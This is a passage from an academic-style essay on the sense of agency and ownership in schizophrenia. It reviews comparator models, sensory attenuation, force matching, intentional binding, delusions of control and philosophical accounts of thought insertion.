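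When people move their eyes, for example, the image on each retina shifts, but the world seems to stay still because the brain has predicted the shift. If they press gently on an eyeball, the world appears to move because the brain has issued no ordinary eye-movement command from which to predict the change.

The brain also seems to subtract the predicted part of a sensation, so people feel their own touch less strongly than someone else's. This *sensory attenuation* is the usual explanation of why people can't tickle themselves. Researchers can use it to test the comparator without asking anyone about agency.

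*A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* separates two feelings the mechanism might produce. Generating a prediction could by itself give a feeling of having initiated a movement, while a match between prediction and feedback could give a feeling of having produced it. A patient without a usable prediction would lack both feelings, and might feel that someone else had started a movement the patient intended.

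The sense of agency may not be as simple as this. *The psychology of volition* describes an experiment in which people moved a cursor straight ahead while the computer secretly bent its path. They corrected for the distortion with their hands but didn't notice doing so until it reached about 15 degrees. So the brain can register and correct an error without the person noticing. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* goes further and calls Frith's theory seminal but outdated. It argues that the comparator exists mainly to adjust movements before they take effect, and that this is different from working out afterwards who caused something.

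### Weighing one cue against another

On a later view, the brain infers agency from several cues, including motor predictions, the outcomes of actions and prior beliefs. Moccia, di Luzio and colleagues (2023), in *Sense of agency and its disturbances*, explain that more reliable cues have more influence. A cue is reliable if it varies little when nothing relevant has changed, so its reliability can be written as 1 divided by its variance. Its weight is its share of the total reliability:

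weight of prediction = (1/variance of prediction) ÷ (1/variance of prediction + 1/variance of feedback)

Suppose the prediction has a variance of 1 and the feedback a variance of 4. Their reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 1/1.25 = 0.8 for prediction and 0.2 for feedback. If the variance of the prediction rises to 16, its reliability falls to 0.0625. The weights are then 0.2 for prediction and 0.8 for feedback, although the feedback is no more reliable than before.

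Suppose the sense of agency is rated from 0 ("not me at all") to 10 ("entirely me"). The motor prediction points to 9, and the feedback, which includes what else is going on in the room, points to 4. The original weights give 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8, and the new ones give 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The person should therefore be less inclined to say "me", and also less certain, because the variance of the combined estimate rises from 0.8 to 3.2.

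On this view, a person with unreliable predictions should rely too much on circumstances to judge what they caused, and so might disown their own actions in one situation and claim effects they didn't cause in another. On the simple comparator account, a person whose comparator keeps finding errors should disown actions.

### Self-produced touch

Blakemore, Smith and colleagues (2000), in *The perception of self-produced sensory stimuli in patients with auditory hallucinations*, tested people with schizophrenia, people with bipolar disorder or depression, and healthy volunteers. Each person rated how a touch on the left palm felt when they produced it by moving their right hand and when the experimenter produced it. Healthy people and patients without hallucinations or passivity symptoms rated their own touch as less intense, less tickly and less pleasant than the experimenter's. Patients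 with these symptoms rated the two touches about the same, whatever their diagnosis.

The comparator account requires this, since it is meant to explain particular symptoms and not schizophrenia as a whole. But Blakemore and colleagues grouped people who heard voices with people who had passivity symptoms, so their result doesn't show that delusions of control in particular involve a failure of prediction.

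Later evidence has made the link with symptoms less clear. Mariano, Rossetti and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory attenuation deficit and auditory hallucinations in schizophrenia*, combined studies of an early brain response to sound, which is normally smaller when people make the sound themselves. The reduction was weaker in people with schizophrenia, but this didn't depend on whether they heard voices or how severe their positive symptoms (hallucinations and delusions) were. People at risk of schizophrenia showed the same pattern, so a weaker reduction may make someone vulnerable to the illness without producing any particular symptom.

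Salamone, Enmalm and colleagues (2025), in *Altered processing of self-produced sensations in psychosis at cortical and spinal levels*, studied touch in 35 patients with psychotic disorders and 35 matched controls. Participants stroked their own left forearm or had an experimenter stroke it. The researchers expected the difference in brain activity between the two kinds of touch to be smaller in patients, but it did not differ significantly between the groups. Patients did show more activity in one region of the right temporal lobe when they touched themselves.

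The groups' spinal cord responses also differed. When the researchers stimulated a nerve near the thumb, the timing of the response in the neck depended on who was stroking the arm, but less so in patients (effect size 0.33, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium). In an exploratory test of the faintest touch people could detect, the difference between self-touch and other-touch was again smaller in patients (effect size 0.28, p = 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05). The touch measures predicted negative symptoms, not delusions. Salamone and colleagues suggest that this is because their patients were taking medication and had few positive symptoms. That is plausible, but a sample like this also makes the study a poor test of an explanation of delusions of control.

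Studies of healthy people avoid the problem of medication. In *The positive dimension of schizotypy is associated with a reduced attenuation*, Asimakidou, Job and Kilteni (2022) gave 100 healthy adults pairs of taps on a finger and asked which tap was stronger. In one condition, participants produced the first tap themselves. Those with more unusual beliefs and perceptual experiences showed slightly less attenuation (a correlation of −0.26). They were also less precise in judging self-produced taps (a correlation of 0.34 with the smallest difference they could detect), but not external ones. Noisier predictions would make judgments of self-produced sensations less precise, so this result fits the reliability view particularly well. But none of the participants had a delusion, and correlations of this size leave most of the variation unexplained.

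### Force matching

In a *force-matching* experiment, a motorised lever presses on a person's finger, and the person then tries to reproduce the force, either by pressing on the finger with the other hand or by moving a joystick or slider that controls the lever. Healthy people press too hard with the hand, because attenuation makes their own push feel weaker than it is. They are much more accurate with the joystick, probably because they have no practice predicting what it will do to their finger.

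When 19 patients with schizophrenia and 19 healthy volunteers did this task, the patients were more accurate. The excess made up 43.5 per cent of the force the volunteers applied and 27.5 per cent of the force the patients applied. For a target of 1 newton, the volunteers would press with about 1.8 newtons and the patients with about 1.4. The groups performed equally well with the joystick.

The joystick result matters because people with schizophrenia often have movement problems. Joseph, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Schizophrenia and disordered sensorimotor control*, cite a meta-analysis in which 7 per cent of patients with psychosis who had never taken antipsychotic drugs had involuntary movements. General clumsiness should have affected joystick performance too. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* supports this reasoning with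 a computational model, in which comparing direct pressing with joystick use separates the effect of prediction from other sources of error, such as poor memory for the force.

The main finding has held up. *Reduced sensory attenuation is related to aberrant interoceptive influences on intentional binding* (2025) found significantly weaker attenuation in 33 patients than in 37 healthy people. Evidence linking attenuation to delusional thinking is less consistent. Among 28 healthy young adults, Teufel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between attenuation and scores on a questionnaire about delusion-like ideas, but no significant correlation with scores on a second, similar questionnaire. When 102 healthy volunteers later did the task, their force matching was unrelated to such traits.

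Weak attenuation is also not specific to schizophrenia. *A Bayesian Account of the Sensory-Motor Interactions Underlying Symptoms of Tourette Syndrome* notes that patients with functional movement disorders show it too. These patients have movements that look voluntary in some respects but feel involuntary, and they don't usually believe that another agent is making them.

Weak attenuation also does not prove that the forward model has made a bad prediction. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* reproduces the healthy overshoot in a computer simulation without any subtraction. In this model, the brain becomes less confident about sensations the person is producing, so they feel weaker. Patients might therefore predict their sensations correctly but fail to lower their confidence in them. Force matching alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

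### Intentional binding

When people press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they tend to judge the keypress as later than it was and the tone as earlier. This perceived shortening of the interval is called *intentional binding*. Early experiments found it for voluntary movements but not for passive ones, so researchers adopted it as a measure of agency that doesn't require asking people whether they caused the tone.

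The first experiments found stronger binding in patients with schizophrenia, although one might expect weaker binding if their sense of agency is weakened. The first five rows of the table show experiments that Moccia and colleagues review, and the last shows the 2025 study that also tested force matching.

| Experiment | Patients | Healthy people | Binding in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haggard and colleagues | 8 | 8 | Stronger |
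| Franck and colleagues | 19 | 24 | Stronger, with a passive movement in place of the tone |
| Voss and colleagues | 24 | 24 | Stronger |
| Hauser and colleagues | 30 with early signs of psychosis | 30 | Slightly stronger, but not significantly |
| Graham-Schmidt and colleagues | 39 | 43 | Longer intervals felt shorter than they did to healthy people |
| *Reduced sensory attenuation is related to aberrant interoceptive influences on intentional binding* | 33 | 37 | Stronger, but not significantly |

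Voss and colleagues' experiment suggests a reason for the stronger binding. A keypress produced a tone on either 50 or 75 per cent of trials. Healthy people's judgements of when they had pressed the key shifted more when a tone was likely, so they were relying mainly on prediction. Patients' judgements depended on whether they heard a tone, not on how likely it was. Those with more severe positive symptoms relied least on prediction. This fits the reliability view, since people with poor predictions should give more weight to outcomes. However, Hauser and colleagues found that people with early signs of psychosis relied on prediction more than healthy people did, which complicates this explanation.

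Of these experiments, the one by Graham-Schmidt and colleagues is the most relevant to delusions of control because it compared patients with and without passivity symptoms. The 24 patients without these symptoms judged the interval differently after a passive movement than after their own movement or someone else's. The 15 patients with the symptoms judged the interval similarly in all three cases. This could mean that they have trouble distinguishing their own movements from other people's, but the group was small.

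Recent results are less consistent. *Altered sense of agency in schizophrenia* (2024) reports median binding of 162.7 milliseconds in patients and 135.8 in healthy people, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). *Errors or Adaptations?* (2026), a critical review, describes an experiment by Rossetti's team in which patients had reduced or absent binding. The team took this as evidence of a weakened link between action and outcome. The review's objection is that depression, which is common in schizophrenia, also reduces binding.

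Binding may be a poor measure of agency. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the early comparisons with passive movements had methodological flaws, and that later experiments found just as much binding without any intended action. People may perceive causes and effects as closer together in time, as *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* also suggests. *Increased temporal binding during voluntary motor task under local anesthesia* shows that a change in sensation can strengthen binding, so patients' results might reflect sensory differences.

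Strong binding can occur without a strong sense of agency. Moccia and colleagues report that ten patients with corticobasal syndrome, a degenerative brain disease, showed increased binding in the more affected hand, and that binding was greater in patients with more severe alien-limb symptoms.

### From "not me" to "someone else"

The main objection to explaining delusions of control by the comparator is that an error can suggest that a movement was not one's own, but not that somebody else made it. When a gust of wind moves a person's arm, or a doctor's hammer makes their knee jerk, the feedback doesn't match any prediction, but the person doesn't believe that someone else is controlling them. Evidence from patients with functional movement disorders strengthens the objection, because they have weak sensory attenuation and movements that feel involuntary, but usually no delusion about who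 is responsible.

One reply is that the movements in delusions of control are purposeful, unlike a knee jerk, and people tend to look for a mind behind a purposeful movement. But the movements of an anarchic hand are purposeful too, and patients seldom conclude that someone else is making them. Perhaps the difference is that movements in delusions of control match what the patient intended. Another agent who moved the patient's arm exactly as the patient intended would have to know the patient's mind, which might be why patients mention hypnotists and computers in the brain. This explanation is speculative, and it works only if the patient really has the intention.

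In a more detailed reply, Lane points out that people also show binding when they watch someone else's hand, though not when a machine pulls a rubber hand. Binding could therefore make a movement seem like an agent's without indicating which agent. He proposes that, in patients with passivity symptoms, strong binding makes their own movements seem deliberate, while the lack of attenuation makes the accompanying sensations unusually vivid, as if someone else had caused them. Together, these would make the movement feel like another agent's action. This is an ingenious use of the awkward binding results, but it depends on binding being stronger in these patients, which the newer experiments have made doubtful.

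Others look for the missing step in the patient's beliefs. Salamone and colleagues describe the view that weak low-level predictions produce a stream of unexplained errors, and that the brain compensates with strong high-level beliefs that explain them away. On this account, the belief "My grandfather is moving my foot" explains why the foot feels so strange. The delusion could persist because each new error seems to confirm it. But people with an anarchic hand have even stranger movements to explain, and most don't form such a belief. Something else must make an outside agent seem a good explanation to people with schizophrenia.

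Hearing voices may partly explain why some patients attribute their movements to someone else. Giersch and colleagues cite research in which patients with schizophrenia who heard voices reported more symptoms from a group that includes delusions of control than patients who didn't hear voices. Someone who already hears a hostile voice can blame a strange movement on the speaker. Delusions of control in patients who hear no voices would need a different explanation.

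Graham, Waters and colleagues, in *Deficits in Agency in Schizophrenia, and Additional Deficits in Body Image*, take the more promising approach of comparing patients with and without passivity symptoms. Both groups had disturbances of agency, but those with passivity symptoms also had trouble representing the body and with internal timing, and a bodily illusion persisted in them even when the experimenters introduced delays or spatial separation. Graham and colleagues propose that these patients connect their movements too readily with outside events, and so come to feel that an external agent controls them. Their proposal would explain why many people with schizophrenia have weak attenuation but no delusion of control, but not why a patient would blame a person rather than, say, a simultaneous noise in the street.

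## Thought insertion: is ownership lost, or only agency?

Most people know what it is like for somebody else to move their body, as when a doctor lifts their arm. But other people can't do our thinking, even though they can give us ideas by talking to us. Yet Billon (2011), in *Does consciousness entail subjectivity?*, reports that about one in five people with schizophrenia at some point find thoughts in their minds that they say are not theirs.

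Philosophers disagree about whether patients with thought insertion lose only the sense of agency for the thought or also the sense of ownership. If ownership can disappear, then a person can be aware of a thought that doesn't feel like their own, and mineness is an extra feature that experience usually has but sometimes lacks. If only agency disappears, inserted thoughts resemble the movements of an anarchic hand, which patients still recognise as theirs.

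### What patients describe

Philosophers have relied heavily on two reports. One is from the patient who attributed "Kill God" to a man named Chris. The other is from a woman who was looking out of a window and thinking that the garden looked nice when "the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews come into my mind". She said there were no other thoughts in her mind at the time, and compared her mind to a screen on which Andrews, a well-known broadcaster, projected his thoughts like pictures. In both reports, the thoughts come from outside and belong to a particular man.

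These features are less typical than they seem. Henriksen, Parnas and Zahavi, in *Thought insertion and disturbed for-me-ness (minimal selfhood) in schizophrenia*, describe a man who denied that anyone was inserting thoughts into his head. When questioned further, he said he did have thoughts he considered alien, but that they were probably just there and had not come in from anywhere. A woman reported thoughts about death that were not her own, but added, "I can't say that they are yours or someone else's." Patients' own thoughts also rarely stop during an episode. Patients can usually tell their own thoughts from the alien ones, though they can't always explain how. One very reflective patient could not decide whether the thoughts were strange because of their content or because of the way they appeared.

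Some patients are unsure whether the thoughts are alien. Hoerl, in *On Thought Insertion*, quotes a man who described such a thought as light and inspirational. It felt logical and fitted what he already suspected, but he would "wonder if that's me". A woman told the same interviewer that her own thoughts might have the same content, "but the feeling isn't the same". The thoughts are also not always unwelcome. López-Silva, in *Self Awareness and the Self-Presenting Character of Abnormal Conscious Experience*, quotes a patient of the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers who was happy to have them and said they came "like a gift". He also quotes Elyn Saks, a law professor who has written about her schizophrenia. She remembered ideas that she instinctively knew belonged to the houses around her, although she never heard the houses speak.

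Clayton and Grover (2026), in *Dream Insertion*, describe a variant of thought insertion that they had not found in the literature. A 34-year-old man with schizophrenia believed that a CIA agent was putting scenes into his dreams. During a normal dream, the hallway of the agent's building would suddenly appear, or a short scene like a video clip, such as a man drowning in a river. He said, "These dreams are not mine and they are his work."

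His doctors asked how he distinguished these scenes from ordinary dreams, which people rarely control either. He answered that they felt different, as if the agent had put "his own signature that I can feel" on them. So a lack of deliberate control alone doesn't explain why he disowned them. This is one man's memory after waking, and he declined a sleep study, but his answer bears directly on the dispute about agency. Clayton and Grover suggest that he misattributed agency, but that doesn't explain why he accepted his other dreams as his own.

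### A mistake nobody should be able to make

Suppose you smell a skunk in your garden, see several animals and decide that the smallest is the skunk. The smell is good evidence that a skunk is nearby, but not that the smallest animal is the skunk, so you could be right that there is a skunk but wrong about which animal it is. Palmira uses this example from the philosopher James Pryor to explain *error through misidentification* in *Immunity, Thought Insertion, and The First-Person Concept*.

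Introspection seems to leave no room for this kind of error. If you notice by introspection that someone is thinking about rain, you can't then wonder whether that someone is you. Ludwig Wittgenstein made this point, and Sydney Shoemaker named it *immunity to error through misidentification*. Palmira defines the judgement "a is F" as immune if the grounds for it could not justify "someone is F" without also justifying "a is F".

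The patient who thought "Kill God" seems to have been right that the thought was occurring and right about its content, but wrong about whose it was. *Fractured Phenomenologies* points out that we normally assume a thought in someone's mind must be theirs, though we would never assume that about a laptop in someone's room.

One defence of the principle is that it was never meant to cover such cases. In *Immunity to error through misidentification, introspection and thought insertion*, Salje (2016) argues that it excludes only false positives, in which a person uses introspection to claim someone else's thought as their own. Patients with thought insertion make a false negative error, because they reject a thought that is really theirs. Palmira objects that a false negative can also be a misidentification. For example, Palmira counts it as misidentification when a visitor to Yellowstone concludes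 that the park is not in the Rocky Mountains, because the visitor is mistaken about which places are in the Rockies.

Palmira defends the principle differently. To refute it, a patient would have to deny, from introspection alone, that a thought is theirs, and the introspection would have to be of the same kind as everyone else's. Palmira argues that no case proposed so far meets both conditions. The patient who blamed Chris is a poor candidate, since that belief probably draws on more than introspection. The woman who couldn't say whose thoughts about death she was having is a better candidate, because she had no theory about where they came from. But she might still have been interpreting an odd experience, and her introspection might not have been working normally.

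### Can patients mean what they say?

John Campbell, whose work started much of this debate, thinks the patients are making a reasonable mistake. On his view, owning a thought requires both being aware of it through introspection and having produced it. Someone who is aware of a thought but doesn't experience having produced it has some reason to deny that it is theirs.

In *Thought Insertion and Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, Coliva (2002) rejects this use of the symptom. She gives her reasons in a second paper, *On What There Really Is to Our Notion of Ownership*. Campbell's view implies that a person could be introspectively aware of a thought that someone else had produced. Coliva thinks this is logically impossible, and that what the patients say therefore cannot be taken literally. She also asks why doctors treat the patients as ill instead of correcting them, if the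 patients have only made a reasonable mistake about who produced a thought.

The second argument is weak. Billon replies that doctors treat these patients because they are suffering, and that being ill does not make what someone says meaningless. Attempts to correct patients also tend to fail, and the man with the inserted dreams could not be talked out of his belief at any of his reviews. Coliva's logical point is stronger, but it concerns what can be true, and people can sincerely believe impossible things, as many amateur mathematicians did when they thought they had squared the circle.

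Henriksen and colleagues give a more practical reason not to take the reports literally. They describe a patient who firmly denied hearing voices because she believed that the voices she heard belonged to real people on the other side of the world. A psychiatrist would still say that she was hearing voices. Similarly, a patient who says that a thought is "not mine" may not mean what philosophers mean by a loss of ownership. Patients often say at first that it is as if someone else had produced the thought, and come to mean this more literally as the illness develops.

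Billon proposes the opposite rule: if a patient says that a thought doesn't feel like theirs, we should accept this unless we have independent evidence against it. He notes that many patients describe their symptoms reliably and that some explicitly reject a metaphorical reading. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because Billon's rule is useful only once an interviewer has found out what the patient is claiming. It is difficult to apply to a single sentence written down fifty years ago, like the one about Eamonn Andrews.

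### Something that happens in me but that I don't do

The most common reading is that patients lose agency but keep ownership. Lynn Stephens and George Graham, who developed an influential version in the 1990s, built on Harry Frankfurt's observation that the verb "to think" sometimes describes an activity, as in "I am thinking carefully about what you said", but that thoughts also simply occur to people. So someone can say without contradiction that a thought occurred in their mind and that they didn't think it. On this reading, the patient with the thought "Kill God" knows it is in their own mind and denies only having produced it.

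Stephens and Graham think that people decide whether a thought is their own doing by asking whether it fits their picture of themselves. In their example, Mary, a young mother who sees herself as caring and competent, finds the words "Bad mother" going through her mind. The words express nothing she recognises in herself, so she gets the impression that someone else is speaking to her.

Gallagher agrees that the problem is agency but disagrees with this account about where it arises. *Agency and Ownership in the Case of Thought Insertion* (2016) argues that people who are deliberating are aware of it at the time, and don't have to work it out afterwards from how well the result suits them. When this awareness fails, the thought itself feels alien, so the patient who disowns it is reporting an experience. Stephens and Graham think instead that the patient has drawn a mistaken conclusion, possibly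 from an experience that was not unusual in itself.

The woman Hoerl discusses offers some support for Gallagher. She said that her own thoughts might have had the same content as the alien ones, and that the difference was in how they felt. So a clash with her picture of herself does not seem to have made the thoughts alien to her. But her remark is still a judgement about her experience, made in answer to an interviewer's questions, and it is only one case.

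### Thoughts that nobody chooses to have

The main problem for both versions is that people constantly have thoughts without feeling that they produced them. A tune comes into your head, or you stand on a balcony and suddenly think of jumping. You didn't choose these thoughts, and the second may alarm you, but you don't suppose they are someone else's. Billon lists several other kinds of thought that raise the same problem.

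| Kind of thought | Sense of agency | Does the person accept it as theirs? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate reasoning | Present | Yes |
| Unbidden thought, such as a tune | Absent or weak | Yes |
| Obsessional thought | Absent, often despite strong efforts to stop it | Yes |
| Controlled thought, which the patient believes someone else is directing | Absent | They can |
| Inserted thought | Absent | No |

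Obsessional thoughts are a particularly good test because the lack of control is so obvious. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder fight their thoughts and find that fighting makes them come back more often. They can feel extremely passive, yet they still say that the thoughts are theirs, which is partly why they find them so frightening.

Some patients believe that another person is controlling their thoughts and still regard those thoughts as their own. Lacking agency for a thought and believing that someone else is in charge of it therefore can't be enough to make a patient disown it. Billon infers that inserted thoughts must involve a loss of ownership. His inference depends on psychiatrists having correctly distinguished patients with inserted thoughts from those with controlled thoughts, which might be hard to do with someone as hesitant as Hoerl's patients.

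Metzinger (2015), in *M-Autonomy*, argues that most ordinary thinking is not under our control. He defines mental autonomy as the ability to set rules and goals for one's own thinking and, above all, to stop it, and he claims that we lack this ability for about two thirds of our conscious lives. Part of his evidence comes from studies that interrupt people at various moments to ask what is on their minds, which show that attention lapses far more often than most people would guess. Someone absorbed in a daydream cannot decide to end it, because they haven't noticed that they are daydreaming. Metzinger describes this as ownership without agency. If he is right, people usually think without a sense of agency, so its absence can't by itself explain why a few people disown a few of their thoughts.

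A defender of the agency reading could reply that daydreamers don't notice their lack of control, while patients with thought insertion feel it as an intrusion. This is a fair criticism of any argument that relies on mind-wandering alone, but it doesn't apply to obsessional thoughts, where people feel the lack of control acutely.

### Attempts to save the agency reading

Stephens and Graham answer that obsessional thoughts fit the person's self-image, whereas inserted thoughts clash with it. Billon shows that this gets the psychology of obsession wrong. About 90 per cent of people have had intrusive thoughts similar in content to obsessional ones. A loving parent, for example, may suddenly think of hurting their child. Most people dismiss such a thought, but someone prone to obsessions worries that it reveals a hidden side of their character. So they first accept the thought as theirs and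 then start to doubt their self-image. People recovering from the disorder still have these thoughts and accept them as their own, even after they stop believing that the thoughts reveal anything about their character.

Gallagher earlier answered that people anticipate even their unbidden thoughts in some minimal, indefinite way, and that this anticipation is missing when a thought seems inserted. Billon objects that an ordinary thought can come as a complete surprise. If Gallagher insisted that the person must have anticipated the thought simply because they didn't disown it, he would be assuming what he needs to prove.

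Hoerl suggests that obsessional patients and patients with schizophrenia lack agency in different ways. He compares two experiments in which people saw beads drawn from one of two jars. One jar might hold 85 pink beads and 15 green, and the other the reverse. People could ask for as many beads as they liked before deciding which jar the beads came from. In one experiment, obsessional patients asked for 8.86 beads on average and healthy people for 4.8. In the other, patients with schizophrenia asked for 2.38 and healthy people for 5.38.

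Hoerl suggests that obsessional patients keep returning to a possibility they can't dismiss, so the thought remains theirs to consider, whereas patients with schizophrenia find the matter settled without weighing the alternatives. They might then feel like bystanders to a conclusion they never reached. This fits the man whose thought felt logical and arrived like "a piece of information". But as Hoerl acknowledges, a task about probabilities is very different from thought insertion. The averages also come from patients with schizophrenia in general, many of whom presumably never had inserted thoughts.

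Pedrini (2016), in *Rescuing the 'Loss-of-Agency' Account of Thought Insertion*, takes a broader view of agency. She accepts that people don't usually produce their thoughts on purpose, but argues that having a thought normally involves understanding what it would be to act on it and being ready to give causes and reasons for it. She proposes that this readiness makes people feel involved in their thinking, and that it breaks down locally in thought insertion. This account deals well with idle thoughts, which a person can take up and question even if they arose unprompted. It might also cover obsessional thoughts, since the parent who is terrified of hurting the child understands what acting on the thought would mean. But the man in Hoerl's example asked himself why he had thought something at that time of day, which looks like a request for a reason, and he still disowned the thought.

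### Arguments that ownership is lost too

Lisa Bortolotti and Matthew Broome conclude that patients lose ownership as well as authorship. Pedrini explains that, for Bortolotti, the patient cannot *endorse* the thought, whatever produced it. Endorsing a thought means standing by it as something one believes or wants. People who say "I don't know where that came from, it's not what I think" are refusing to endorse a thought.

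Obsessional thoughts are also a problem for this proposal. The loving parent doesn't endorse the thought of hurting the child but never doubts whose thought it is. The man in Hoerl's example seems to be the reverse case, because his thought felt logical and matched his suspicions, yet he said he didn't think it was his. On this evidence, endorsing a thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for owning it. In *Thought insertion*, Sousa and Swiney discuss a similar proposal by Jordi Fernández and argue that a version of the agency reading does better.

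Lane (2012), in *Toward an explanatory framework for mental ownership*, reaches the same conclusion about ownership by a different route. He argues that perspectival ownership of a thought does not guarantee mineness. In his terms, a person can host a thought without owning it. His best evidence is a case unrelated to schizophrenia. DP, a 23-year-old man, began to complain of "double visions" after a frightening episode on a long flight. He saw objects normally, but did not immediately recognise that he was the one seeing them, and needed "a second step" to realise this. He had no delusions or inserted thoughts, and psychiatric and neurological examinations found nothing else wrong.

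If DP described his experience accurately, his seeing had perspectival ownership from the start and acquired mineness only a moment later. His report separates the two more cleanly than any report of thought insertion does, partly because DP had no theory about anyone else. However, he is a single patient describing a very fleeting experience. He may also have experienced the seeing as his all along and been slow only to judge that it was. Lane's case shows how mineness could be missing from an experience, but not that it is missing from inserted thoughts.

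Metzinger says that patients have no sense of agency or ownership for these thoughts. His model may explain why that feels so different from a daydream. Nobody steers a daydream, but it remains part of the self-model, so it belongs to the subject. An inserted thought would have dropped out of the self-model and become something the subject is directed at, as when looking at a picture. The woman who compared her mind to a screen described almost exactly this. But her image is unusual, and patients who say their alien thoughts are "just there" give less support to the idea that patients watch such thoughts from a distance.

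### Gallagher's reply

Gallagher accepts that patients disown the thoughts but denies that the disowning comes first. In *Relations Between Agency and Ownership in the Case of Schizophrenic Thought Insertion* (2015), he argues that his critics use a more demanding notion of ownership than he does, and that ownership in their sense ultimately depends on the sense of agency. For him, ownership only requires experiencing oneself as having the thought, whereas the critics mean something more like claiming it as one's own. A patient may refuse to claim a thought because it already felt alien, and Gallagher holds that it felt alien because something had gone wrong with the sense of agency.

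This is a plausible account of how some patients come to disown a thought, but the cases in the table count against it as a general claim about ownership. If claiming a thought depended on having a sense of agency for it, people with obsessions would disown theirs, and they don't. Patients with an anarchic hand also lose agency over the hand's movements but rarely disown the hand. Gallagher could say that losing agency only sometimes leads to disowning, but he would then need to identify what else is required, and that additional factor would be what distinguishes thought insertion.

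DP's case is also awkward for him. DP had difficulty with seeing, which doesn't ordinarily involve a sense of having produced anything, but he needed no second step when he started an action himself. His sense of agency therefore seems to have been intact, while his visual experience lacked mineness. His ease with actions could be a sign that agency helps to make experiences feel like one's own, but his own agency can't be the whole explanation, because he also had no difficulty when he watched other people act.

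### Aware of a thought without consciously thinking it

Billon accepts that ownership is lost but wants to keep the principle that every conscious thought feels like one's own. He reconciles the two by denying that inserted thoughts are fully conscious. He distinguishes *phenomenal consciousness*, which a state has when there is something it is like to be in it, from *reflexive awareness*, which allows a person to notice a state and report it. He proposes that an inserted thought has only reflexive awareness. The patient knows that the thought is there and what its content is, as one might know the content of a message, but there is nothing it is like to think it.

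To explain why patients nevertheless say that the thought is in them, he suggests that a thought seems to be inside us because we don't have to move to become aware of it and can't get away from it by walking off. If a small screen inside your skull displayed someone else's thoughts, you could read them without moving and couldn't walk away from them, but they would still feel like another person's. On this view, philosophers who infer ownership from the words "in my mind" mistake a remark about location for one about ownership.

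Billon's account explains the test cases of unbidden and obsessional thoughts, which feel like one's own because they are phenomenally conscious. It also suggests that inserted thoughts and hallucinated voices are closely related, since both are thoughts that a patient is aware of without living through them. In support, he cites a study in which only 10 of 50 patients who heard voices described them as having an auditory quality.

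Evidence for the central claim is harder to find. Patients talk about how inserted thoughts feel. The man Hoerl discusses called his "a light feeling", and the woman said hers felt different from her own thoughts. Billon can answer that they are describing what it is like to be presented with the thought, rather than what it is like to think it. These would be hard to tell apart from any report, so his proposal is difficult to test. López-Silva, who agrees with him that mineness is missing, takes it as obvious that there is something it is like to have an inserted thought.

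### Disturbed but still there

Henriksen and colleagues object to sorting features into lost and kept. They hold that for-me-ness, their term for perspectival ownership, must survive, because the alien thoughts trouble the patient precisely by appearing in the patient's own mind. Thoughts in other people's minds would not have this effect. But they also deny that for-me-ness is untouched. They compare it to water mixed with red fruit syrup, which is still water but has no clear layer left at the bottom.

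They base this on experiences that often precede psychosis. A patient may feel that thoughts are at a distance or occupy a certain part of the brain. One said that he looked out through his eyes "from a retracted point" and could see his skull at the edge of his vision. Another had to read his thoughts like subtitles to find out what he was thinking. On their account, thought insertion is the end of a gradual process. The patient's thoughts first feel distant. Some of them then seem not to be the patient's doing, and later not the patient's at all. Finally, the patient concludes that someone or something else is producing them.

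This brings in much that philosophers had ignored, and it could explain why obsessional patients don't disown their thoughts, since they have no such general sense of distance from their own minds. The claim about for-me-ness is less clear. An experience seems either to have perspectival ownership or to lack it, and Henriksen and colleagues insist that every experience has it. They describe what is disturbed using William James's phrase about the "warmth and intimacy" of our own thoughts. Warmth can fade by degrees, but it sounds much more like mineness than perspectival ownership.

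### Which disagreements are about words

Separating the two kinds of ownership narrows several of these disputes. Everyone in the debate accepts that an inserted thought appears only to the patient. Zahavi calls this for-me-ness and says it is never lost, while Lane calls it hosting and says it isn't enough for ownership, so they could agree about every patient. Henriksen and colleagues note that López-Silva has since argued that patients lose mineness but keep for-me-ness, a combination that is hard to see when both are called "ownership".

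Campbell's disagreement with Gallagher is also largely verbal. Both think that the patient is aware of the thought but lacks the experience of producing it. Billon points out that they differ mainly because Campbell counts producing a thought as part of owning it fully. Coliva's objection to Campbell is about concepts too, since she denies that anyone could be introspectively aware of a thought without being its producer. No discovery about patients would change her mind, because she would redescribe any patient who seemed to be a counterexample.

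Other disagreements depend on facts that researchers could investigate. Gallagher thinks the thought feels alien before the patient forms any view about it, and Stephens and Graham do not. To compare these accounts, an interviewer would need to ask about the experience before the patient has settled on an explanation. Henriksen and colleagues expect a long period of growing distance from one's thoughts, whereas Billon describes inserted thoughts as occurring only occasionally, sometimes while the patient is otherwise functioning normally. Following people from before their first episode would help to show which pattern is more common, though both accounts might be right about different patients.

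*Authorship and Control over Thoughts* (2015) concludes that the experience of thought insertion is still too poorly studied to support a full theory. The most useful evidence might come from patients who have both controlled and inserted thoughts. They could say whether the inserted thoughts feel even less under their control, or whether the lack of control is the same and something else makes them seem foreign. The man with the inserted dreams gave the second kind of answer when his doctors asked about his signature dreams and his ordinary ones.

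## Thought insertion: how a thought could come to seem someone else's

Frith hoped to explain delusions of control and thought insertion with a single mechanism. If people feel that they made a movement because a comparator predicted it correctly, perhaps they feel that they produced a thought for the same reason. Campbell developed the idea in more detail, and Patel sets out the steps in *Thought Insertion without Thought*. A person's beliefs and desires generate a command to think something. The command produces the thought, and a copy of the command serves as its prediction. When the thought that the person finds by introspection matches the prediction, it feels like their own doing. In thought insertion, the prediction is missing, so when the patient finds a thought such as "Kill God", it feels imposed from outside.

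### What would the command for a thought be?

It is much less clear what the comparator compares for a thought than for an arm movement. A command to think that the garden looks nice, or a prediction of that thought, would have to specify that the garden looks nice, so whoever produced it would already be having the thought. Gallagher pressed this objection. It threatens a regress, because an intention to think something would itself be a thought that needed an intention behind it.

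Campbell answered that the comparison happens unconsciously and keeps a train of thought on course. Gallagher replied that people can keep their thinking on course by consciously following it, which would make an unconscious comparator redundant. But studies of mind-wandering show that people often lose track of their thinking without noticing, so conscious attention may be less reliable than he assumes.

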